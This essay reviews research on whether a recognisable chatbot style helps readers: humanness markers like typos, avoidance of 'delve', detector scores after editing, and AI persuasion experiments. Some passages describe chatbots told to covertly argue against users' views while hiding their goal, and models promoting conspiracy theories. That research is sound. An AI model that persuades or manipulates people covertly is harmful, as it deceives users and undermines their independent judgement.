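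Lachmann and colleagues expect people to use costly signals when they meet only once, when nobody can check the claim, or when the gain from lying exceeds the expected punishment. All three conditions may apply to an email from a stranger. They apply less to a columnist who writes for the same newspaper every week and whose editor can ask to see notes and drafts. The theory therefore predicts that readers will usually accept the columnist's word, but that the stranger may need a costly signal to be believed.

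### Apologies and other mental proofs

Readers often care less about who typed the words than about the sender's state of mind. In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) use the term "mental proof" for an observable action that gives evidence of something unobservable, such as an intention or an understanding. Their main example is an apology. Saying "I'm sorry" proves little, because the person apologising wants forgiveness whether or not they are sorry, and has already given the other person a reason not to trust them.

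A good apology gives evidence of both understanding and effort. It describes what happened and why it hurt, which is hard to do without understanding the other person. Wojtowicz and DeDeo compare this to a proof of knowledge in cryptography, in which someone shows that they know a secret by doing something that would be very difficult without it. A good apology also takes effort, which makes it a costly signal. An apology fails if it is accurate but looks effortless, or if it is heartfelt but misunderstands the offence.

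Effort can be informative even when a task is equally hard for everyone, because some people gain more from doing it. Someone who values a friendship will spend an evening thinking about how to repair it, while someone who doesn't value it will not bother. This is an exception to the rule that a signal must be harder for some people to send than for others. It helps much less with signs that a person wrote the text, because someone who uses AI may want to be believed just as much as someone who writes without it.

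A chatbot weakens both kinds of evidence because it can produce a detailed, thoughtful apology from a short prompt. This would explain why lighter AI help damaged apologies less in Glikson and Asscher's experiment, since the writer still does the thinking when AI only corrects the grammar.

Chatbots may weaken the evidence of a writer's knowledge less than the evidence of their effort. If someone uses a chatbot to write to their sister, they still have to tell it that they missed her concert and that she had saved them a seat, so those details still show that they remember. But the chatbot can explain sensitively why the empty seat was hurtful, so the explanation no longer proves that the writer understands. The sister could find out more by talking to them, because she can ask questions they didn't prepare for. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that proofs of knowledge are often easier to give in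 an exchange than in a single written message.

Signalling theory predicts that the loss of fluent prose as a signal will fall hardest on people who have no other way to earn trust. A student in a country without a reliable system of qualifications could once impress a distant professor with a thoughtful email. If a chatbot can write an equally good one, the professor has less reason to reply. A student from a well-known university can still mention the university. Spence's example showed that everyone can gain when a signal disappears, but the student without reliable qualifications would lose their only signal.

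### What if AI lowers costs without making them equal?

AI may make writing easier for everyone without removing the difference in effort between people. Wojtowicz and DeDeo themselves raise this objection to the argument that AI destroys these signals, which depends on that difference disappearing. If AI halves the effort for both groups, some difference remains, and the signal keeps some of its power.

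If the costs in Spence's example are halved, education costs the less productive workers y/2 and the more productive ones y/4. The two conditions then hold when y\* is between 2 and 4, instead of between 1 and 2. Employers can restore the separation by demanding twice as much education. Similarly, a client who no longer learns much from a tailored proposal could ask for a detailed plan or a small sample of the work.

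Readers can't raise the standard for a humanness marker that writers either use or don't use, because there is no higher level to demand. Suppose AI halves the marker's cost, from 4 to 2 for human writers and from 15 to 7.5 for the other group. The marker still separates the groups when being believed human is worth 5, but when it is worth 10, both groups will use the marker. A marker can therefore keep working in everyday messages and fail where more is at stake, even though human writers still face a much lower cost.

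Making signals easier to send can also hurt honest senders. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, give the example of a professor who writes recommendation letters. Half the students are strong and half are typical, and only the professor knows which. A strong letter takes the professor 4 units of effort. On the same scale, the professor values a job for a strong student at 10 and for a typical student at 6. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 2 from hiring a typical one.

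Apart from an equilibrium in which the employer ignores all letters, the game has one that lies between separating and pooling. The professor writes strong letters for all the strong students and half of the typical ones. Two-thirds of the strong letters then describe strong students, so the employer breaks even on average by hiring from them:

(2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 2) = 0

The employer hires two-thirds of the students with strong letters. A strong letter for a typical student is therefore worth 6 × 2/3 = 4 to the professor, which equals its cost.

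If AI cuts the cost of a strong letter to 1, the professor would want to write one for every typical student, and the employer would lose money by trusting them. The balance returns only when the employer hires one-sixth of the students with strong letters, because the professor's expected gain from writing one for a typical student (6 × 1/6) then equals its cost. Strong letters are then as accurate as before, but a strong student's chance of getting the job has fallen from 67% to 17%, and the professor's average gain has fallen from 4/3 to 1/3. The professor would be better off promising not to use AI, but can't make the employer believe the promise.

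On Freelancer.com, tailored proposals lost much of their value as a signal, but not all of it. Among proposals written without the website's AI tool, those that took longer were still better tailored after ChatGPT's release, though the link was weaker than before for the same freelancer. This is what one would expect if AI had reduced the differences in the effort tailoring takes without removing them. But Galdin and Silbert couldn't see who had used a chatbot outside the website. Their data also end in July 2024, so employers may not have finished adjusting.

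## Are people adopting markers of humanness, and do the markers work?

Some writers now add typos and slang, or take out em dashes, so that readers won't think a chatbot wrote their text. Press reports show that people do this, but not how many do. One researcher tested whether writers who expected an AI check managed to sound more human, and readers found their texts only slightly more human, if at all. Chatbot users can also add most of the popular markers as easily as anyone else. Meanwhile, people may be picking up some lesser-known habits of AI writing.

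### Moving towards and away from other speakers

In the 1970s, the social psychologist Howard Giles began to develop accommodation theory, which explains how people adjust their speech to each other. Speakers converge when they move towards another person's way of talking, often because they want that person to like or understand them. They diverge when they move away from it, often to stress that they belong to a different group. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Bourhis and Giles, an interviewer with an English accent disparaged the Welsh language to people who were learning it. Those who valued their Welsh identity answered in a stronger Welsh accent.

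A writer who gives up em dashes to avoid sounding like ChatGPT is also diverging, but for the benefit of human readers. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a University of Amsterdam master's thesis, compares this with what the linguist Michael Halliday called anti-languages, such as the slang of thieves and prisoners. Speakers of an anti-language have to keep renewing it because its words stop marking the group once outsiders use them. For example, speakers of Verlan, a French slang that swaps syllables, turned "arabe" into "beur" and later "beur" into "rebeu". Unlike thieves, who can agree on new words among themselves, someone writing to strangers has nobody to agree with and still has to make sense to them.

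People who read chatbot answers every day may start using the same words because they see them so often, even if they have no wish to sound like a chatbot. Someone who avoids "delve" on purpose could therefore still pick up "crucial" without noticing.

### Typos, slang and missing dashes

A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by To Vima as *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn't Use AI*, describes several people who try to sound human. Sarah Suzuki Harvard, a copywriter in Brooklyn, fears being falsely accused of using AI and adds exclamation marks and phrases such as "hey yo, for real" to her posts. Ryan Johnson, who stopped using AI for his business blog last autumn, includes obscure quotations from *The Office* that he thinks a chatbot wouldn't suggest. Readers still write to ask whether he uses AI.

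Others in the report edit AI-assisted text in much the same way. Garrett Marcy, a financial account coordinator in Florida, takes out the em dashes and will leave in an accidental typo. Sean Chou, who has co-founded several technology companies, replaces the em dashes in his LinkedIn posts with pairs of shorter dashes. Andy O'Bryan, who runs an online group for entrepreneurs interested in AI, says he keeps finding a single mistake in an otherwise perfect paragraph. He assumes the author put it there as a disguise, so a typo can already make a reader like him more suspicious.

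A reporter chose these examples, so they can't show how common the practice is. In them, honest writers and chatbot users adopt the same markers at the same time, as signalling theory predicts when a marker takes almost no effort to adopt.

Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, thinks that the meaning of typos has changed. Her earlier research found that people on dating sites took them as a sign that someone was uneducated or didn't care. *Does a typo prove you're human?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes her comment to *Time* that a typo now "maybe signals that you actually do care". *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that *The Atlantic* used the same remark in May in an article called "The Typo Vibe Shift". Ellison also says that there are no established norms yet for writing with AI. Her remark about typos is an expert's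 tentative interpretation, not the result of a test on readers.

Research suggests that readers don't consistently treat mistakes as a sign of either human or AI writing. Mezeklieva notes that readers in Jakesch and colleagues' 2023 experiments tended to associate grammatical errors with AI, while more recent studies found that people take a lack of errors as a sign of AI. A deliberate mistake could therefore lead some readers to think a person wrote the text and others to think an AI did, and some may only think the writer is careless.

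### Who got rid of "delve"?

The best-documented sign that writers may be avoiding words associated with AI is the decline of "delve" in research papers. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of about 1.29 million papers posted between 2018 and 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share their work. "Delve", "intricate" and several other words favoured by ChatGPT became much more common after its release, then started to decline in April 2024.

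Geng and Trotta's main evidence that authors were avoiding these words is the timing. In March and April 2024, two papers by Weixin Liang and colleagues had listed words that were typical of AI, including "intricate", "pivotal" and "realm". The use of "significant" kept growing. Geng and Trotta had identified it as an AI word that April, but their paper had only 11 citations, compared with 87 and 58 for the two by Liang and colleagues. They also suggest that "significant" is too ordinary to make a reader suspicious.

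Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta answer that the decline began too early for that. This is a good argument against GPT-4o, but it doesn't rule out models released earlier, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 in March 2024 or OpenAI's updated GPT-4 Turbo in April.

Authors can avoid the words and still use a chatbot. Geng and Trotta asked a small version of GPT-4o to revise abstracts without using four of the listed words. It still used them, but less often. An author who had heard about "intricate" could have given a chatbot the same kind of instruction, or deleted the word from the finished text.

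Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, favour the explanation that models stopped producing words like "delve". They analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Papers that never mentioned language models showed nearly the same peak, so the extra uses weren't just quotations from chatbots. Over the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23.

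Both teams found that some AI words declined while others kept rising, but they explain this differently. Geng and Trotta think authors used the famous words less because they had heard about them. Kosch and colleagues argue that authors who were avoiding AI words would have dropped all of them, so the models must have changed. "Underscore" supports their argument because researchers had publicly named it as an AI word too. But it never became as notorious as "delve", so fewer authors may have known to avoid it.

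The CHI data can't settle the timing because the conference publishes its papers only once a year. Authors submitted the 2024 papers in September 2023, before the lists of AI words appeared, so both explanations predict a peak in 2024 and a fall afterwards. Kosch and colleagues also didn't measure what any model produced.

Their figures do count against one form of avoidance. If people who write without AI had given up "delve" in large numbers, its frequency should have dropped well below the level of 2022. Instead it went back to almost exactly that level, as if only the chatbots' contribution had disappeared. (A few remaining chatbot uses could be hiding a small drop among human writers.)

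The two explanations are also compatible. The decline started early, which fits the idea that authors were avoiding the word. Newer models also overuse "delve" less, according to research that Mezeklieva cites, which would help keep it rare. The same bad publicity may have influenced both authors and developers. To separate the two causes, researchers could have every model version from early 2024 revise the same set of older abstracts, then check whether "delve" became rarer in the models' output before or after it became rarer in published abstracts.

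Em dashes have instead become more common in CHI papers. Kosch and colleagues counted them in a way that doesn't depend on how a paper encodes them, and found that the rate stayed between 0.68 and 1.41 per 1,000 words through 2025, then jumped to 2.08 in 2026. That jump comes from only one year's conference, but it fits the increase that Pew Research Center found across the web. Some people have certainly stopped using em dashes, but there is no sign of a general decline, even though the em dash is probably the most famous marker of AI writing.

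### Are people starting to write and talk like chatbots?

Speech is better evidence of convergence than writing, because a chatbot may have written any given paper but can't have an unscripted conversation for a guest. Yakura and colleagues studied podcasts and academic talks, and used a synthetic control, a forecast built from other words with a similar history, to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. They found that the use of words ChatGPT favours grew by roughly 25% to 50% a year after its release, as Mezeklieva reports. Some speakers may have prepared their remarks with a chatbot. Others may have picked the words up from colleagues, but that would still be a change in how people talk if the words first came from chatbots.

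Written evidence is harder to interpret, because a collection of texts will become more uniform if some of its authors paste in chatbot prose, even if nobody's own style has changed. According to Kosch and colleagues' summary, a study of about 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* found that style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. The effect was smaller in news articles than in Reddit posts and scientific papers.

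Kosch and colleagues present their CHI results as evidence against this kind of homogenisation. From 2021–2023 to 2024–2026, a measure of the variety of words within each paper rose by 18.9%, and the variation in sentence length didn't change. But papers with varied vocabularies can still resemble each other. Their more relevant measure is the share of four-word phrases that appear in at least two papers. It was between 0.37% and 0.41% for most of the 2010s, peaked at 0.45% in 2025 and returned to 0.39% in 2026. By this measure, CHI papers became slightly more alike for a few years, starting in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

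The same caution applies to other apparent signs of AI influence. CHI papers have become denser, with longer words and fewer uses of "of", "is" and "are". But words began getting longer around 2021, in papers submitted more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI sped up a change that was already under way, though they can't separate AI's effect from the effect of CHI removing its page limits in the same year.

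Averages can also hide people moving in opposite directions. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) followed 2,100 people on Discord, a chat platform, from before ChatGPT's release until 2024. They counted a text as AI-like if a recent Llama model could predict it much more easily than an older type of model that they had trained only on writing from before 2022. On this and several other measures of style, 18% of the people moved towards AI-like writing, 21% moved away from it or stayed distinct from it, and 41% changed moderately. The rest didn't fit any group.

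The average score on Discord rose by 23% by the middle of 2023, then fell 18% from its peak, which would put it almost back where it started. Doshi and Li interpret the fall as deliberate avoidance of a stigmatised style, but they didn't ask anyone about their reasons. People may instead have pasted in fewer chatbot answers once the novelty wore off. The score could also reflect new expressions unrelated to AI, although Doshi and Li adjusted for changes of topic.

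The evidence suggests that people mainly avoid the features that have a bad reputation. In research abstracts, "delve" declined while "significant" kept spreading and "is" and "are" kept getting rarer, which Geng and Trotta attribute to AI. In Labov's terms, writers are avoiding a few stereotypes while the indicators, which hardly anyone notices, keep spreading.

### What happens when people try to sound human?

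Mezeklieva tested whether people would run out of ways to make a text seem human if an AI model kept learning their methods. The 105 participants, all native English speakers, worked in 21 chains of five. The first person in each chain edited a news article of about 200 words, written by GPT-5.2, to convince an imaginary professor that a human had written it. Each later person edited the previous person's version and also saw two sample texts in which GPT-5.2 had imitated that person's edits, as if the model had already learned them.

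A chain would have ended early if two people in a row had thought they hadn't made the text seem more human, but no chain did. Five people did report failure, and three of them were the last in their chain, so the task may have been getting harder. Participants judged their own success, and people who have just spent 20 minutes on a text are likely to think they improved it. Nobody else rated the results, so the experiment shows that people could keep finding things to change, but not that the changes would have convinced a reader.

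Typos mattered much less here than in the press reports. After two rounds of editing, the articles contained about 0.7 errors per 100 words, or one or two per article, and the rate then stayed about the same. The overall increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Most errors involved punctuation, capital letters or grammar, and misspellings were rare.

Vocabulary changed the most, becoming less varied with almost every round. People trying to sound human seem to have done it mostly by writing more simply. This fits with how Russell and colleagues' untrained readers tended to blame any "fancy" word on AI. But Mezeklieva had no comparison group that edited the articles for another purpose, and people asked only to improve a news article might have simplified it too.

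Sounding like oneself takes more than a generic human style. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 81 people, using kinds of writing where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apologies. Participants wrote some of the texts alone. For others, they supplied a few details, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini and edited it to match their own style.

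The researchers compared the texts using a model trained to give similar scores to writing by the same author. For the tasks where participants cared most about style, editing raised the average similarity to their own unassisted writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered similarity to chatbot text from 0.73 to 0.69. The edited texts were still more similar to chatbot text, and to other people's edited drafts, than to the participants' own unassisted writing. These figures may exaggerate how machine-like the texts were, because people vary their style between texts more than the chatbot did. A participant's unassisted texts also came from different tasks, so an apology might have been compared with wedding vows.

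Editing can sharply lower the score an AI detector gives a draft. One participant edited an apology to a friend for shouting in an Italian restaurant, introducing British spellings, adding "to put it mildly!" and making about one change for every three words. The detector Pangram had rated the original almost certainly machine-written, but its score fell almost to zero after the edits. Another participant changed fewer than one word in ten of a set of wedding vows and left both em dashes in place, and Pangram's score didn't change.

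Participants thought their edited drafts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone. Some had removed em dashes or words such as "dive", so perhaps they removed the tells they knew about and didn't notice the rest, or noticed other features and didn't mind them. Baumler and colleagues can't say which, and they didn't show the texts to the friends and future spouses who would normally read them. A reader who knows the writer well might notice more than the writer did.

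In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work with a chatbot available. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text, and nine did not. Then 251 judges compared pairs of texts, one from each group, and chose the one they thought a human had written. The judges weren't told that both writers had access to a chatbot. They chose the warned writer's text 54.1% of the time.

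Tabach treats this as a small but reliable effect, because 1,999 random guesses would be very unlikely to produce it. But the guesses all concern the same 41 texts, and a few unusual writers could easily produce the difference. One of the warned writers never used the chatbot, and judges chose that person's two texts 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the figure for the warned group falls to 52.1%. Random guessing on the remaining roughly 1,800 comparisons would produce a result at least that far from 50% about 7% of the time, even if every comparison were independent. Tabach also assigned people to the groups alternately rather than randomly.

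The warning may have changed how people worked more than how they wrote. Warned writers tended to spend longer on the task, and some didn't use the chatbot, while everyone in the other group did. Yet the two groups' texts were very similar in contractions, personal pronouns and variation in sentence length, and most people in both groups pasted in the chatbot's text almost word for word. Tabach suggests that the judges noticed something these measurements didn't capture. A simpler possibility is that the texts written without AI seemed the most human.

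### Which markers are hard to fake?

The table applies the cost conditions from signalling theory to six markers. It compares what each marker would cost an honest writer with what it would cost someone who passes off a chatbot's text as their own. The entries are judgements, and costs will vary from person to person.

| Marker | Cost to someone who wrote the text | Cost to someone whose chatbot wrote it | Is faking harder? |
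|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | Almost none, but may look careless | The same | No |
| Slang | Almost none in casual writing | Almost none | Rarely |
| Personal detail | Some privacy | Low, unless the reader can check | Sometimes |
| Handwriting | The time it takes to write | About the same | No |
| Draft history | Low, if software saves it | The work of inventing a plausible one | Yes, for now |
| Meeting in person | Time and perhaps travel | The same, plus preparation | Usually |

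Typos may hurt honest writers more than people who fake them. A well-known professor who writes "teh" looks busy, while a job applicant may look careless, and someone writing in a second language may seem to have poor English. Chatbot users can choose a harmless mistake and put it where it does the least damage. Software also makes such markers easy to copy. To Vima reports that the start-up Writehuman sells a program that makes AI-generated text sound more human and updates it every month to follow current trends. A program like that could easily add typos too.

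Slang works slightly better as a marker if it is very new or known only to a small group. Mezeklieva describes a proposal by Lau and colleagues that "brain rot" slang, which is absurd and changes quickly, helps young people set themselves apart from AI. An outsider using a chatbot may slightly misuse the latest expression, which members of the group know without trying. But this only works with readers who would notice the mistake, and it is no use in a cover letter.

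The value of a personal detail as a marker of humanness depends on what the reader already knows. A reader has to know the writer to tell whether the grandmother in an essay existed. Even then, a true detail shows only what the sender remembers, not who wrote the sentence around it.

Similarly, handwriting is weak evidence of who composed a letter. Copying out a chatbot's letter takes about as long as copying out one's own, and it skips the work of composing. A handwritten condolence note can still show that the sender was willing to spend half an hour on it, which may be what the recipient cares about. Handwriting is better evidence of authorship in an examination hall, but only because someone is watching the candidates write.

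A draft history is the saved record of how a document was written, including false starts and deleted paragraphs. People who write in software that keeps this record already have one, while a chatbot user would have to fake it by typing the text in slowly and inventing believable revisions. That may be too much trouble for a weekly homework assignment but worth it for a book contract. This difference in effort would shrink if software could produce a convincing history automatically. Some honest writers also have no history to show, because they draft on paper or work out whole paragraphs in their heads, so a teacher who requires one would suspect them too.

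Meeting in person helps because the reader can ask unexpected questions, which a real author can answer more easily than a faker. The journey itself doesn't distinguish them, since both can make it with the same effort. An articulate faker could still do better than a shy author, especially if the author is speaking a second language. Meetings are also practical only when a lot is at stake, so people are unlikely to use them to check who wrote an email.

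## Does a recognisable style protect people from machine persuasion?

A recognisable style probably gives people little protection from machine persuasion. In most experiments, political arguments change people's opinions about as much when readers know that an AI wrote them as when they don't. A warning that the AI is trying to persuade them protects readers much better, but they can't get that information from a writing style. Readers who rely on stylistic signs of AI writing may also become less careful with machine-written text that lacks them.

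The hopeful argument is that chatbot prose works as an unintended warning label, so nobody has to pass a law or attach a real one. A campaign can have a model write thousands of messages, but if they all sound like a chatbot, readers will notice and give them less weight.

How much this helps depends on two quantities. Let e be the number of points by which a message would change the average reader's opinion if nobody recognised its source. Let d be the share of readers who recognise it, and δ the fraction by which those readers discount it. Readers who recognise the source move by e(1 − δ) and the others by e, so the average effect is

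d · e(1 − δ) + (1 − d) · e = e(1 − dδ)

If a message has a full effect of 10 points, and the 60% of readers who recognise its style discount it by 30%, the average effect falls only to 8.2 points. If every reader recognised the style, the average would still be 7 points. For the average effect to halve when 60% recognise the style, those readers would have to discount the message by 83%.

Most readers don't seem to suspect AI unless something prompts them, so d may often be low. Experiments that tell people who wrote a message can measure δ separately.

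### Do people discount a message when they know a machine wrote it?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test, run in July 2024. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

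This is good evidence that labels have little effect, but weaker evidence about δ. Without a label, 31% of participants already thought an AI had written the message, so some of them may have been discounting it too. The human label gives a cleaner comparison. AI-labelled messages moved opinions by 1.04 points less than human-labelled ones, which would make δ about 0.1. That difference was not significant, but the confidence interval extends to 2.89 points, or a δ of about 0.3. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who didn't believe their label, the gap grew to 1.82 points and fell just short of significance. The data are therefore consistent with a modest discount or none. Among older participants, the AI label did reduce persuasion, with opinions moving 3.13 points less than under the human expert label.

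Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested labels in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. But 98–99% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think participants probably recognised the chatbot by its polished, information-rich style, though the chat format may have helped.

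Here d was close to 1, as the hopeful argument requires, and people still changed their opinions by more than 12 points. However, the comparison can't be used to measure δ, because people in both groups knew they were dealing with an AI. To measure δ, researchers have to make some people believe that the AI is human. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Boissin and colleagues did this with AI conversations about conspiracy theories and found that the AI was similarly persuasive whether or not people believed it was human.

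Knowing that a message came from an AI can even make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI couldn't really hold an opinion or had a fixed one, so there was little point in trying to change its mind. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were also more open to an opposing political message when they thought it came from an AI.

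Some earlier research seems to contradict this. The literature survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a human. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds a little. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels made people think a text was less accurate and reduced their interest in the policy it described, but had no significant effect on their support for the policy.

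For arguments about policy, then, δ is probably small, and 0.3 looks high. There is much less evidence about other kinds of message.

### Does it help to know the motive?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the same AI label plus the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue and that it should hide its goal. Support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. These participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, an effect the AI label alone did not have.

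In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a model that argued against most participants' views. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48.1%. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole hardly fell, so people seem to have become more careful about persuasion without turning against the technology.

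It therefore seems possible for readers to discount machine persuasion by about half, but they do so because they know about a motive. A recognisable style could have the same effect only if readers took it as a sign of an attempt to persuade them. It would be an unreliable sign, because a chatbot uses much the same style to explain how to descale a kettle. Readers would probably also get used to a style they met many times a day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that even an explicit disclosure of motive may lose some of its effect with repetition.

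### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite debaters (among them four world champions) and professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation unrelated to politics.

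| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

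Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether their partner was an AI or ask them to guess. Many probably suspected it, because the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI's effect of about 13 points already includes any discounting caused by those suspicions. People would have to discount its arguments by a further 36% to make it only as persuasive as the debaters.

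When the researchers made the AI write at about the same length and speed as the debaters, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. This hints that recognition had not been holding the AI back much. However, the shorter replies also contained fewer facts, which could have hidden a small benefit from seeming human.

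The effect faded over time by much more than distrust of the AI's style could plausibly have reduced it. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the conversations they could follow up. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

People in these experiments agreed to discuss a particular topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. In the study, 3,160 registered voters in three American states used a chatbot built by the researchers for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject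 came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Everyone knew they were using a chatbot, so recognising a machine can't explain the difference. The hidden persuasion mostly failed because basic income rarely came up. It appeared in only about 3.4% of that group's conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about economics. When the chatbot raised the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of the effect may also have faded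 before the final survey. Among users whose chats had offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, still under a third of the open conversation's effect.

Users did not know about the secret instruction, but some noticed its results. They rated the chatbot about 0.13 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" them than users of the ordinary version did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it. Both chatbots had the same general style, so users had presumably noticed what the chatbot kept saying. However, noticing a motive does not always protect people from persuasion. People rated the openly persuasive chatbot far higher on trying to persuade them, and it still moved support by 21 points.

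Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world. For chatbots that people choose to use, Velez and colleagues offer the good explanation that few conversations give the chatbot a chance to persuade. People have much less of this protection against a campaign that contacts voters itself and picks the topic.

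### How can people distrust an author but accept the argument?

Several experiments have found that people think less of an author they believe used AI, but don't think less of the text. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), participants read news, travel advice, health information and jokes that people had written. They felt more negative about the creator when they thought AI was involved, but their judgements of the content didn't change.

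A message that consists mostly of facts may still persuade a reader who dislikes chatbots, because its argument doesn't depend on the author's character or experience. For example, a text might argue for cheaper buses by mentioning that fares have risen by 40% while the number of passengers has fallen. The reader has to believe the figures, but people often accept specific claims without checking them.

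Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the version that wrote like a debater made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so people seem to respond to the quantity of information whether or not it is true. These are correlations, so they don't show whether each claim adds to the effect, whether more claims raise the chance that one will appeal to a particular person, or whether a long list just looks like a strong case.

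Trust is also a poor guide to whether an AI is telling the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that a participant was unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. People who talked to a model promoting the theory rated the model more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people who talked to one debunking it. Discounting AI arguments because of their style alone would not correct this, because it would weaken the debunking as well.

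The discount could be larger for messages that depend on who is speaking. "I lost my job when the plant closed" gives readers little reason to be persuaded if nobody lost a job. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labelling AI messages may do little to make them less persuasive because they tend to be logical and based on evidence, and they expect labels to have a larger effect if models write more personal, human-sounding appeals. A recognisable style could then protect readers from invented testimony, although anyone who invents testimony has a strong reason to remove the signs of AI writing.

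### What if the tells are missing?

Readers who treat chatbot style as a warning may also treat its absence as reassurance. Research on misinformation has found a similar problem with warning labels. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 24 news headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans. For one group, they marked six of the 12 false headlines as disputed by fact-checkers. Compared with people who saw no warnings, this group rated the marked headlines as somewhat less accurate and the unmarked headlines as more accurate.

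This can happen even if people reason sensibly. A headline may lack a warning because it passed a check or because nobody has checked it yet. As long as a reader thinks the first is possible, the missing warning is some evidence that the headline is true. In a second experiment, about which headlines people would share, the researchers also marked some true headlines as true. The effect disappeared and even slightly reversed, because readers no longer had a reason to think unmarked headlines had passed a check.

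Labels for AI images have a similar effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 people in Germany 12 Instagram-style posts, six of them with AI images, and labelled three of those six. The labels made the labelled images seem less authentic and the unlabelled ones slightly more authentic, with the increase about a fifth the size of the decrease. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same kind of spillover in experiments with 11,044 people. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which AI labels also made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images.

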